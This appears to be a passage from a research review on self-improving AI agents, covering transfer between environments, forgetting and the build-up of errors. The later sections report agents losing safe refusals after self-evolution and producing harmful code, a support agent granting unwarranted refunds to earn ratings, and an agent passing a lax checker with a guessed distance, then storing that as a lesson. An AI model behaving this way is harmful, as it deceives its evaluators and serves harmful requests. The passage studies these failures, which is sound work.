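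Liu and colleagues acknowledge that four environments are too few to settle whether the type of environment matters. The losses may instead depend on how much each agent learned, since the ALFWorld agent improved most in its own environment and lost most elsewhere. To test this, they trained the Sokoban and ScienceWorld agents for longer. The average loss elsewhere grew to 4.7 points for Sokoban, the same as for WebShop, and to 4.0 for ScienceWorld. Both losses were still smaller than ALFWorld's 6.7, even though the Sokoban agent had now gained more in its own environment than the ALFWorld agent. The type of environment therefore seems to matter, but part of the original ranking came from how far training had gone.

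They then changed one property directly by adding irrelevant text to what the agent saw in half of its practice attempts, such as a remark that the wall is blue or a description of a monitor showing a shopping page. The agent scored 25.8% in ALFWorld after training in WebShop with this clutter, compared with 17.0% after training without it. Across the six combinations of starting model and training environment, the clutter raised average scores in the other environments by 1.2 to 5.3 points. This is better evidence than the ranking because the tasks stayed the same. But 14 of the 15 scores were still below those of the starting models, so the clutter mostly reduced the losses caused by training.

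Results in other environments also depended on whether the model trained on demonstrations before reinforcement learning and whether it wrote out its reasoning before each action. Demonstrations helped preserve performance in the environments they covered. After Sokoban training, the WebShop score fell from 34.4% to 15.0% without demonstrations and from 38.3% to 34.0% with them. The demonstrations did not cover Sokoban, and performance there had no such protection. Written reasoning made a larger difference in some cases. After training in ALFWorld, an agent that wrote out its reasoning succeeded on 30.5% of WebShop tasks, compared with 1.0% for one that acted immediately. Liu and colleagues switched off the reasoning during both training and testing, so some of the gap may come from the test conditions.

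### When training narrows what an agent tries

To do well in an unfamiliar environment, an agent has to try different things. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, found that reinforcement learning can reduce the variety of what an agent tries. They trained small models on Sokoban, Frozen Lake and Sudoku. These games were presented as grids of symbols, which are much less familiar to a language model than ALFWorld's English sentences. The table compares how often the models succeeded on a single attempt with how often they succeeded at least once in eight attempts.

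| Qwen2.5-1.5B | One attempt | Within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, before training | 16.3% | 47.3% |
| Sokoban, after training | 25.6% | 34.0% |
| Frozen Lake, before training | 17.2% | 49.2% |
| Frozen Lake, after training | 22.1% | 30.7% |

Training can raise an agent's success rate per attempt while reducing the number of puzzles it solves at least once in several tries. Suppose that before training an agent can solve 50 of 100 puzzles, each on 30% of its attempts. It succeeds on 15% of all attempts and solves about 47 puzzles at least once in eight tries. After training, it solves 34 puzzles on 75% of attempts and never solves the rest, including some it used to solve occasionally. Its success rate per attempt rises to 25.5%, but it can't solve more than those 34 puzzles however many times it tries.

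The mathematics of the training partly explains this. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) show in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that rewarding an action the model already favors makes its choices less varied, while rewarding an unlikely action makes them more varied. A model's favorite actions are often its better ones, so training usually reduces variety. Once an action has become very rare, the agent has little chance to learn that it works. Petrenko and colleagues propose changes to the algorithm that preserve variety, and report that models trained this way remain easier to train in a new environment.

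The effect varied by model and environment in Chen and colleagues' experiments. On Frozen Lake, success within eight attempts fell for all four models. On Sokoban, it fell sharply for one model, hardly changed for another and rose for two. In ALFWorld and WebShop, both measures improved. In one Sokoban run, success within many attempts rose for the first 400 training steps, then declined over the next 600.

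*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning slightly widened the range of questions a model could answer. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions with a search tool. On questions where one search depends on the result of another, the number it could answer within 64 attempts rose from 77 to 81 out of 100. Training it instead to imitate expert solutions to the same problems lowered the number to 73. On mathematics problems without a search tool, which the training did not cover, the number stayed at 84. The changes are small, but together with the ALFWorld results they suggest that the narrowing is a risk in unfamiliar environments and not an inevitable result of reinforcement learning.

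### Learning how the environment works first

Chen and colleagues suspected that their agents explored badly because they did not understand the games, so the researchers taught an agent how a game behaves before rewarding it for winning. The agent plays some games, and before each move it describes the board and predicts what the board will look like next. The system replaces these descriptions and predictions with the true boards. The model trains on the corrected records, then goes through ordinary reinforcement learning.

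With this preparation, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's single-attempt success rate reached 59.8% on Sokoban and 70.9% on Frozen Lake. Its success rate within eight attempts also rose, to 69.5% and 75.0%.

Part of the improvement comes from the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets, which the method also adds to the agent's view of the board. Coordinates alone raised the Sokoban score from 25.6% to 52.7%, so learning to predict accounts for only the last seven points. On Frozen Lake, coordinates alone reached 27.6%, and prediction accounted for most of the improvement. The predictions also had to be accurate, since the Sokoban score was 39.2% when the model trained on its own uncorrected descriptions. The method therefore depends on a simulator that provides the exact state of the game. The results come from single training runs.

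Training on Sokoban with this method did not help the agent play Frozen Lake. It succeeded in 15.9% of Frozen Lake games, compared with 17.2% for the untrained model. Both games involve moving around a small grid, so this should have been one of the easier transfers between environments. Learning the rules on a small Frozen Lake grid did speed up later training on a larger grid with the same rules.

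Knowledge of how environments respond may transfer better between environments that have more in common. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that learned to predict a computer terminal's responses to commands. Its score for predicting web search results also rose, from 20.2 to 32.0, and its scores for software tasks and other tools improved as well. These scores measure only prediction, which is a different skill from choosing good actions.

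### Do larger models transfer more?

The agents that Xi, Liu, Chen, Zhai and their colleagues trained have at most 8 billion parameters. Experiments with such small models can reveal effects such as training in one environment ruining performance in another, but not how large those effects would be in a leading model. A model that already searches sensibly has little to gain from SearchQA, and one that has practiced in thousands of environments may be less likely to treat BabyAI's list as normal. Which environments count as unfamiliar also depends on the model. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that Chen and colleagues tested for comparison, solved every Frozen Lake map within eight attempts without any training on the game. *EnvScaler* (2026) reports that the benefit of reinforcement learning varied with model size, probably because larger models explore better.

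Two studies from Surge AI, a company that builds training environments, used much larger models. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained GLM 4.6, which has 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 customer-support tasks in a simulated computer-parts retailer. One pass through the tasks raised the model's success rate on held-out tasks at the same retailer from 25.4% to 36.8%. Its success rate also rose from 68.7% to 76.1% on τ²-Bench's retail tasks, which involve similar work at a different company, and from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon, a set of 108 long tasks in 32 applications, many of them unrelated to customer support.

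The Toolathlon results show no sign that training narrowed the range of tasks the model could solve. The share of tasks it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 29.6% to 35.2%, and the share it solved in all three rose from 9.3% to 17.6%.

In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B on 363 office tasks, none of which involved software engineering.

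| Success rate or score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out office tasks | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-Bench | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 44.9% | 47.7% |

The software repair result is the clearest case of transfer to a different kind of work. Records of those tasks suggest that working habits carried over. The agent ran a formal test in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5%, and made much shorter changes to the code. Checking one's work is the sort of general habit that Kim and colleagues found in written lessons about programming.

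The larger models gained about 5 points on average in outside tests, compared with 3.4 for Xi and colleagues' agents. Model size is one possible reason, and task similarity is another. The office and customer-support tasks use many tools and have much in common with the outside tests, whereas a household and a web shop have little in common. The office tasks also reused some of Toolathlon's tools. Qwen3.5-122B did not learn only from its own experience, because it began by imitating 3,000 successful records from another model, Kimi K2.6. The study does not separate the effects of the two stages. Each study trained one model once, and neither repeated the training in a simpler environment, so it remains unclear whether realism caused the transfer, as the Corecraft study suggests.

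Qwen3.5-122B's performance declined when it went through the same 363 tasks a second and third time. In *Agent-World* (2026), increasing the number of training environments from zero to 1,978 raised the average score on four outside tests from 18.4% to 38.5%, with the largest improvements coming before the number reached 500. By contrast, *SEAL* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning on one set of tool-use tasks raised average scores on other sets by only about one point. When the training environments changed along with the agent, the gains were 2.2 to 4.3 times as large.

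## Does learning new tasks damage what the agent could already do?

Learning new tasks can damage what an agent could already do, even if its weights never change. An agent that learns through text usually has one prompt, one memory store or one folder of files for all its tasks. If it rewrites its prompt to do better on database questions, it will also use the rewritten prompt when a customer asks it to book a flight. Space is also limited, so a new rule may replace an old one.

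Training can similarly damage old skills, because every task uses the same weights. The damage varies a lot. Xi and colleagues trained agents in one environment and then another, and the agents kept most of their earlier skills, but agents in the Meta study often lost skills they had recently learned.

### Four streams of changing tasks

Chen and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Mila (not the team that studied exploration) tested ReasoningBank, GEPA and Meta-Harness, three methods that leave the model's weights frozen. All three used Gemini 3.6 Flash. The agent worked through blocks of 50 tasks, with one kind of task per block, and nobody told it when the kind changed. Its only feedback after each task was whether it had succeeded.

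| What changes | Order of the blocks |
|---|---|
| Topic | Three BIRD databases: Formula 1, a programming forum, thrombosis |
| Workflow | BFCL requests with details missing, then complete BFCL requests |
| Domain | ScienceWorld, complete BFCL requests, the Formula 1 database |
| All three | Forum database, Formula 1 database, incomplete BFCL requests, complete BFCL requests |

After each block, the researchers froze the harness and tested it on held-out tasks of every kind in the stream, including kinds the agent had not yet seen.

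Let $A[t,k]$ be the agent's accuracy on tasks of kind $k$ after $t$ tasks of the stream, and $B_k$ its accuracy before the stream began. The block for kind $k$ starts after task $\sigma_k$ and ends with task $\tau_k$, and the whole stream ends with task $T$. *Plasticity* is what the agent gains on a kind of task by the end of that kind's own block:

$$P_k = A[\tau_k,k]-B_k$$

*Forgetting* is how much accuracy it loses between then and the end of the stream:

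$$F_k=\max(0,\ A[\tau_k,k]-A[T,k])$$

*Interference* is the harm that earlier blocks do to a kind of task the agent has not yet practiced. It averages the losses over the $M_k$ tests that come before the block starts:

$$I_k=\frac{1}{M_k}\sum_{0<t_m\le\sigma_k}\max(0,\ B_k-A[t_m,k])$$

*Stability* is $S=-(\bar I+\bar F)$, where the bars stand for averages over all kinds of task. A perfectly stable agent scores 0, the highest possible score. Because the formulas count losses and ignore gains, random variation between tests makes every agent look a little less stable than it is.

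### Learning a habit, then its opposite

The workflow stream shows how the measures relate to each other. In the first block, the user leaves out information the agent needs and must ask for. In the second block, the requests are complete, and the agent is penalized for asking an unnecessary question. Both blocks use the same functions and similar-sounding requests.

Before learning, the agent rarely asked a question when a request was incomplete. It usually called a function anyway, and it succeeded on 53.8% of these requests. By the end of the first block, GEPA had written a prompt that led the agent to ask in 29.8% of attempts, and the agent's success rate had risen to 69.3%. GEPA then rewrote the prompt for complete requests, with an instruction to call functions directly. After that, the agent asked in only 11.2% of attempts on incomplete requests, and its success rate on them fell to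 56.3%.

By the end of the second block, the success rate on complete requests was 6.5 points above its level before the stream began. Average plasticity is therefore $(15.5+6.5)/2=11.0$. Average forgetting is $13.0/2=6.5$, and there was no interference, so stability is −6.5. The agent finished an average of 4.5 points above its starting level, but this net figure understates both the 11.0-point gain and the 6.5-point loss.

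The rule "ask if a detail is missing, and otherwise act" would have worked in both blocks. But no request in the second block was missing a detail, so the feedback gave no reason to keep the first half of the rule. The same failure occurred with Meta-Harness in the longest stream. Its agent went from asking a question on 60.8% of incomplete requests to asking on 8.5%, and accuracy fell by 10.2 points.

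### Results across the streams

| Percentage points | ReasoningBank | GEPA | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final gain, topic | +0.3 | −1.7 | −1.5 |
| Final gain, workflow | +4.5 | +4.5 | +4.8 |
| Final gain, domain | +2.6 | +6.2 | +1.6 |
| Final gain, all three | +2.8 | +5.8 | +0.8 |
| Average final gain | +2.5 | +3.7 | +1.4 |
| Average plasticity | 3.3 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| Average stability | −1.9 | −4.3 | −2.1 |

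GEPA learned the most, but it also lost the most of what it could already do. Chen and colleagues conclude that the methods trade stability for plasticity, which fits the comparison between GEPA and ReasoningBank. Meta-Harness doesn't fit as well, since on average it learned less than ReasoningBank and was slightly less stable.

Meta-Harness was stable partly because it rejected many of the edits through which it would have learned. In the topic and workflow streams, at least half of its edits failed a validation check on tasks from the current block. When the researchers made it accept the best available edit every time, its stability fell from −0.3 to −3.1 in the topic stream and from −0.5 to −5.5 in the workflow stream.

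The longest stream shows interference clearly. After two blocks of database questions, GEPA's prompt included instructions to explore the data and test queries before answering. An agent that works this way looks for missing details itself instead of asking the user. Before the agent had practiced on any BFCL tasks, its accuracy on incomplete requests had already fallen 6.8 points below its starting level.

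The agent often forgot an earlier task as the rules for that task came to make up a smaller share of the prompt. In the topic stream, rules from the Formula 1 block fell from 100% of GEPA's prompt to 75.2% and then 40.2%, while the agent's gain on Formula 1 questions fell from 7.5 points to 3.5 and then −2.0. But in the longest stream, the agent kept 6.0 of the 7.0 points it had gained on the forum database, even though the rules for that database shrank to 14.7% of the prompt. Forgetting may depend on whether the few rules that survive are the ones that helped.

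GEPA sometimes avoided forgetting by adding to its prompt while leaving the existing sections intact. In the domain stream, it kept all six sections on ScienceWorld word for word while it added sections on BFCL and BIRD, and the agent did not forget ScienceWorld at all. But in the longest stream, it condensed seven sections on databases into one when the BFCL tasks began.

A common remedy for forgetting is to mix old and new tasks during learning. Chen and colleagues tried this by shuffling the tasks in the longest stream. GEPA's final gain fell from 5.8 points to 0.9, while Meta-Harness's rose from 0.8 to 1.9. With shuffling, the agent keeps encountering every kind of task, but the rules for all of them still have to go in one prompt.

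### Retrieval collision

ReasoningBank never rewrites its lessons, so it can't overwrite an old rule. Retrieving lessons by similarity worked well when the tasks were very different. In the domain stream, once the agent had practiced a kind of task, it never retrieved entries from other kinds while doing it, and it forgot nothing.

The system always retrieves something, though, so before the agent has practiced a kind of task, every entry it reads comes from other kinds of task. In the longest stream, lessons about databases lowered accuracy on incomplete requests by up to 3.2 points below the starting level. Requiring a minimum similarity for retrieval might prevent some of this harm.

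Such a minimum would not prevent *retrieval collision*, in which similar requests need conflicting workflows. Chen and colleagues compared the embeddings of incomplete and complete BFCL requests by cosine similarity, which is 1 for texts with the same embedding. On average, a request's closest match had a similarity of 0.834 to 0.837 among requests of the same kind and 0.835 to 0.840 among requests of the other kind, so the system could not tell the two kinds apart. By the end of the workflow stream, the agent read an entry from the wrong kind on 52% of incomplete requests and 46% of complete ones. Its gain on incomplete requests had fallen from 12.5 points to 4.5.

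In the longest stream, the agent also read the wrong kind of entry on 52% of incomplete requests, but its gain fell only from 5.0 points to 3.8. Collisions therefore don't always reduce the gain much. The size of the drop probably depends on how much the right entry had helped and on whether the agent follows the wrong one.

### Workflows, skills, memory and weights

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, looked for forgetting in four kinds of update and tested a remedy for each. Ordinary learning looks for the agent $R$ with the lowest loss $\mathcal{L}_t$ on the current tasks. Their remedy, *capability-preserving evolution*, adds a penalty $\Omega$ for departing from whatever supported the earlier skills:

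$$\min_R\ \mathcal{L}_t(R)+\lambda\,\Omega(R,R_{t-1})$$

$R_{t-1}$ is the agent before the update, and a larger $\lambda$ protects old skills more but may slow learning. The penalty is a literal mathematical term when the agent updates its weights, but when it updates text, the penalty stands for practical rules about what the agent may change.

In the workflow tests, a model first built a procedure for simple customer-service tasks from τ²-Bench, then revised it after failures on complex ones. Each revision tended to add another check. The checks could prevent an error in a long task, but together they made the agent reject valid actions and give up on episodes it could have saved. The remedy was to remind the model of the original procedure's aims, output rules and precautions at each revision.

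For skills, the agent kept at most 30 reusable methods for solving mathematics problems and deleted the least used when it reached that limit. The remedy was to merge similar skills and protect those that had often been useful. For memory, the remedy was to protect notes that had repeatedly proved reliable. For weights, the models were trained on their own correct answers to medical questions, one subject at a time, and the remedy was to penalize changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier subjects.

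| Accuracy on earlier tasks | Ordinary updates | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow, GPT-5.1 | 41.8% | 52.8% |
| Workflow, GPT-5 nano | 46.8% | 55.7% |
| Skills, GPT-4o mini (algebra) | 82.6% | 84.4% |
| Memory, average of two models | 81.6% | 83.3% |
| Weights, Qwen3-0.6B (anatomy) | 29.4% | 30.5% |

The memory tests also measured accuracy before the new tasks, which was 83.9%. Ordinary updates lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, and the remedy reduced that loss to about 0.7 points. Across all subjects and models, the remedy added 0.3 to 2.6 points in the skill tests and 0.1 to 1.4 in the weight tests.

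The workflow result looks much larger, but it comes from 68 simple tasks. The GPT-5.1 agent solved 27 of them after ordinary updates and 35 with the remedy, judging by the percentages Yu and colleagues give for each type of customer service. The remedy also raised the agent's score on the new, complex tasks from 23.9% to 33.4%. It may therefore have produced a better procedure for every task, in which case only part of the 11-point difference on the simple tasks reflects skills the agent would otherwise have lost.

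### Losing safe behavior

An agent can also lose its habit of refusing harmful requests, and a test of task success would not reveal this. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B write down strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repair, then asked it to write harmful programs. Without the strategies, it refused 99.4% of the requests and produced the harmful program for 0.6%. With them, it refused 54.4% and produced the program for 20.6%. The strategies were added to the model's context and its weights did not change, so it could still refuse.

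Shao and colleagues recovered part of the loss by telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself. With this instruction, it refused 66.9% of the requests.

Changes to a workflow had a similar effect. A system called AFlow searched for a better way to solve programming exercises and settled on writing three solutions and combining them. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The step that combined the solutions favored detailed ones, and working malicious code is more detailed than a harmless imitation of it. Telling the agent to consider safety at this step raised refusals only to 13.1%.

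The researchers also found this loss in models that made up their own training tasks. Safety scores fell gradually over 200 training steps, although the training data contained nothing openly harmful. In one case, extra safety training raised the share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still lower than before self-training.

Memory could cause a much more sudden change. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved well for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. After that one episode, it began to treat refunds as the way to earn good ratings. Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 test cases in which past success pointed toward a harmful shortcut. Models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved unsafely in many of these cases when given memories of the past successes, and in none without them. Because the cases were designed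 to mislead, they show that such failures are possible but don't measure how often they would happen in normal use.

### Why on-policy training tends to forget less

When Dong and colleagues trained an agent on its own lessons, its IF-Eval score held steady, which they credited to on-policy training, or training on the model's own output. Two studies from 2025 examined why such training might protect a model's other skills. Both compared reinforcement learning with *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, usually from another source.

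Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that a task usually has many good solutions, and that on-policy training finds one close to what the model already does. Suppose an agent has three ways to look for a mug in a web shop. It pastes in the whole request 60% of the time, which fails. It searches for key words 30% of the time and browses by category 10% of the time, and both of these work. If training keeps the successes and discards the failures, the agent will search for key words 75% of the time and browse 25% of the time. The divergence of the new behavior from the old is

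$$0.75\ln\frac{0.75}{0.30}+0.25\ln\frac{0.25}{0.10}=\ln 2.5\approx 0.92$$

An agent that learns to imitate an expert who always browses will succeed just as often, but the divergence is $\ln(1/0.10)\approx 2.30$. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping only the successes gives the smallest possible divergence among all behaviors that always succeed:

$$q^{*}=\arg\min_{q} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)\quad\text{such that } q \text{ always succeeds}$$

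Here $p$ is the old behavior and $q$ is the new one. The paper shows that, under some further conditions, reinforcement learning with a success-or-failure reward also ends at the solution closest to the old behavior among those the model can represent.

The researchers then tested whether a model's distance from the original predicts how much it forgets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and checked its other skills on six benchmarks. Reinforcement learning left those skills almost intact, while supervised fine-tuning damaged them as it raised performance on the new task. The best predictor of forgetting was the trained model's divergence from the original, measured on the new task alone. It accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in a small image-recognition network that the researchers could study more thoroughly.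 This measure, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$, takes the divergence in the opposite direction from the proof, so the theory and the measurements don't match exactly.

Shenfeld and colleagues also used the small network to test whether staying close to the original model reduces forgetting. The network had to tell odd digits from even ones, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. The researchers worked out which correct labels would change the network least and used those for supervised fine-tuning. The network then forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Staying close to the original model therefore seems to be what protects old skills, and reinforcement learning is one way to do that.

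In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's gain on the task it trained on and its average loss on other tasks. A negative loss is a slight improvement.

| Percentage points | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
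| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Removing GRPO's penalty for moving away from a reference model made little difference to how much models forgot, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Models trained with an older algorithm that lacks GRPO's advantage calculation also forgot little. The source of the training text mattered more. A model still forgot a lot when it trained on correct answers it had written before training began, but it forgot little or nothing when it wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. An agent may therefore be able to train on recent batches of its own records without collecting new ones at every step.

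Chen, Razin and colleagues also found that divergence from the original model did not always predict forgetting in their experiments.

### Later evidence

Later research has weakened the claim that on-policy training prevents forgetting. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected that earlier tests had used tasks the models partly knew already, so they trained models on five newer image-and-text tasks, one after another. With the best standard reinforcement learning method, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 70.1% when tested on each task right after training on it, but 55.9% at the end of the sequence. Supervised fine-tuning led to more forgetting, with the average falling from 62.8% to 40.3%.

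They argue that forgetting depends on how far a model's behavior drifts on old tasks. The penalty in GRPO measures drift on the current task, which approximates drift on old tasks well only if the tasks are similar. Their method needs no old data. After each task, it marks the weights that changed most and penalizes changing them again. With this method, the average fell only from 69.7% to 67.3%. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights left it at 56.2%, about the same as no protection.

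Distance from the original model may also be too simple a measure. In a small experiment, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared two models that had drifted almost equally far, by a different measure of distance. The one trained on its own output with a teacher's corrections retained 95% of its earlier performance, and the other retained 83%.

For context distillation, *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) found that the learning rate, the size of each training step, mattered more than who wrote the training text. At equal learning rates, off-policy distillation caused less forgetting than on-policy distillation in nearly every comparison. With a low learning rate and a suitable loss, models trained off-policy learned the new task as well as with any method and lost none of their earlier abilities. This conflicts with the results of Chen, Razin and colleagues, whose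 models forgot less at a lower learning rate but also learned less. The difference may come from the training signal, since a teacher can supply probabilities for many possible tokens at each position, while an example answer supplies only one token.

The choice of teacher could also affect forgetting. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) shows mathematically that if divergence determines forgetting, a teacher will cause extra forgetting when its behavior differs from the original model's more than success requires. A teacher that reads lessons could easily differ this much, because lessons can change its style and habits as well as its choice of action.

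Replaying old successes may also protect old skills. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) finds in a theoretical model that supervised fine-tuning keeps an old skill only if the training data includes old examples. In the same model, on-policy training toward a target that includes the old behavior hardly disturbs that behavior, provided the old and new behaviors are distinct enough. The two BFCL workflows would therefore be a hard case, because their requests are nearly the same and only the right response differs.

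## Do errors build up when an agent keeps learning from itself?

Errors can build up within an episode, because every step is another chance to go wrong and one mistake can put the agent in a situation it never learned to handle. They can also build up across episodes, because a wrong lesson changes how the agent acts, and the agent then writes its next lessons from records of those actions.

### Within an episode

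Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and a single mistake ruins the episode. It then completes a 30-step task with probability

$$0.98^{30}\approx 0.55$$

This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the agent can't repair them. In practice, a confused agent often makes several mistakes in a row, and many mistakes, such as opening the wrong drawer, do little harm. If the agent noticed and fixed half of its mistakes, its success rate would be $0.99^{30}$, or about 74%.

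A result from 2010 shows how bad this can get for an agent that learns by copying an expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier:

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

$J(\pi)$ is the learner's expected total cost over $T$ steps, and $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1. $\varepsilon$ is how often the learner's action differs from the expert's in situations that the expert reaches.

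The quadratic growth in errors comes from mistakes that the learner never recovers from. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains that, with an error rate of $\varepsilon$ per step, the first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. A learner that doesn't recover wastes the remaining $T-t+1$ steps of a $T$-step episode. At a 2% error rate, it wastes an average of 7.7 steps in a 30-step episode and 25.6 in a 60-step episode, more than three times as many.

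The expert's records contain few examples of how to recover, because the expert rarely gets into trouble. Ross and colleagues therefore had the learner attempt the task itself. The expert then gives the right action for each situation the learner reached, the learner trains on all the data collected so far, and the process repeats. If $\varepsilon$ now measures errors in the learner's own situations, the bound becomes

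$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over right after it. If the expert can always recover within three steps, the learner in the example loses at most $3\times 30\times 0.02=1.8$ steps. If one mistake can ruin the whole episode, $u$ is close to $T$ and the advantage disappears.

This fits Hao and colleagues' results in ALFWorld, where correcting the student's own attempts worked better than copying a teacher's whole attempts. But both bounds measure the learner only against its expert, so the student can still learn a false lesson that misleads the teacher.

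### How a wrong lesson spreads

A lesson that makes the agent fail may eventually attract a correction. A bad lesson that sometimes works is more dangerous. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, describe one such case. (This team works at Salesforce and is not the one that studied context distillation.)

In a run of ReasoningBank on WebArena, the map site sometimes failed to show a route. One task was to check whether a university in Pittsburgh is within an hour's drive of the airport. The agent took the coordinates from the page's URL, calculated the straight-line distance with the haversine formula, multiplied it by 1.3 to allow for roads, and answered yes. The checker looked only for the word "yes", so the agent passed. It then saved a lesson recommending this calculation as a reliable fallback.

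On later map tasks, the agent retrieved such lessons and used the formula again. The earlier the formula entered its memory, the more often the agent reused it. The timing was a matter of chance, so runs with identical settings ended up with different memories.

A checker can also cause a wrong lesson directly. When the agent was asked how much a customer had spent on a certain day, it correctly answered $0.00, but a bug made the checker reject anything other than "0". The agent concluded that it should look for purchases under other accounts. In Zhao and colleagues' list of four errors, this lesson explains a failure that never happened, whereas the haversine lesson is a false success.

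### More memory, worse results

In *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent accumulates lessons over a long time. GPT-5.6 Sol worked through 450 software tasks, in the same order each time, with AWM, ReasoningBank or their own method, Hippo. At several points they froze the memory and tested the agent on the first 50 tasks it had practiced and on 50 tasks it had never seen.

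AWM and ReasoningBank helped at first, but as their memory stores grew, both came to perform worse than the agent without memory. This happened sooner on the unseen tasks.

| After 400 tasks | Stored lessons | First 50 tasks | 50 unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippo | 83 | 86% | 82% |
| Hippo without deletion | | 72% | 66% |
| Better of AWM and ReasoningBank | 270 and 665 | 62% | 60% |

Song and colleagues suggest two causes. New lessons may crowd out useful old ones during retrieval, or the agent may keep retrieving wrong lessons and acting on them. Only the second is a build-up of errors, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. It also used a single task order, and each test set is so small that a 16-point difference amounts to only eight tasks.

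Hippo makes eight attempts at each task. The same model then judges the attempts, looking for any that failed or that succeeded for the wrong reasons. If it finds any, it compares all eight attempts and writes a lesson that states when it applies. It then compares this lesson with similar stored lessons, discards it if it is a duplicate, and replaces old lessons that overlap or conflict with it. If all eight attempts succeeded for good reasons, the stored lessons don't change.

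On WebArena, Song and colleagues varied these steps one at a time.

| GPT-5.6 Sol on WebArena | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 64.2% |
| Separate summary of each attempt, no deletion | 61.3% |
| Comparison of attempts, no deletion | 70.1% |
| Comparison of attempts, free rewriting of old lessons | 54.6% |
| Comparison of attempts, adding and deleting (Hippo) | 72.9% |

Comparing attempts made the largest difference here, and deletion added only 2.8 points. Deletion mattered much more in the long software experiment, as you would expect if the harm grows with the size of the store. Letting the model rewrite old lessons freely was worse than having no memory. ACE avoids rewriting its playbook for a similar reason.

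Some of Hippo's gain on WebArena comes from tasks that are nearly the same as earlier ones. In about half of the 752 retrievals that Song and colleagues examined, the store already held a lesson from a task built on the same template. For example, the agent learned that a link labeled "Invite team members" leads to documentation, not to the page for adding members. On four similar tasks, it went from no successes in eight attempts to eight in eight.

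Retrying without memory is also a strong alternative. On four of the sites, the agent without memory succeeded in 64.3% of attempts but solved 73.6% of tasks at least once in eight attempts. Hippo succeeded in 71.8% of attempts on those sites. The comparison is slightly unfair to Hippo, because retries help only if something can pick out the successful attempt.

### Agents that judge their own play

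*S³Gym* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents improve when they have to judge their own experience. An agent played 30 practice episodes of a text game with lenient rules and rated each of its actions without seeing the official score. After every three practice episodes, it played three test episodes with stricter or harder settings. The study covered seven games, including Minesweeper, Snake and Tetris, and seven models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5.

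Reading a summary of past experience led to more improvement than reading the full history in 25 of the 49 pairs of model and game. The full history led to more improvement in 21, and three were ties. GPT-5.5, for example, improved more on a chess-piece tracking game with the summary, but far more on Plants vs. Zombies with the full history.

Even the positive results may overstate improvement, because the main measure adds up how far the score rises above its starting level and ignores every fall below it. An agent whose score only fluctuated would therefore seem to improve, especially if its first three test episodes went badly.

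The agents' ratings were only partly reliable. Over 116,117 actions, their ratings of whether an action had earned a reward matched the game's rewards 88% of the time in Plants vs. Zombies but only 50% of the time in the chess game. In several games, most actions earn nothing, which makes a match easy. Rating accuracy had almost no correlation with improvement at the next test (−0.01), but with only three episodes per test, random variation could hide a modest link.

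Shi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on its own practice records, using its own ratings to select or correct actions. In a game about cooperation and cheating, its score started at 0, peaked at 30, and was above 0 after 18 of 19 updates. In Plants vs. Zombies, its score fell from 23 to 6 after the first update and stayed there. Training on unreliable ratings may have caused the drop, but because the score didn't keep falling, this isn't a case of errors building up. Its scores in three other games stayed at 0 throughout.

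### Good advice, same mistakes

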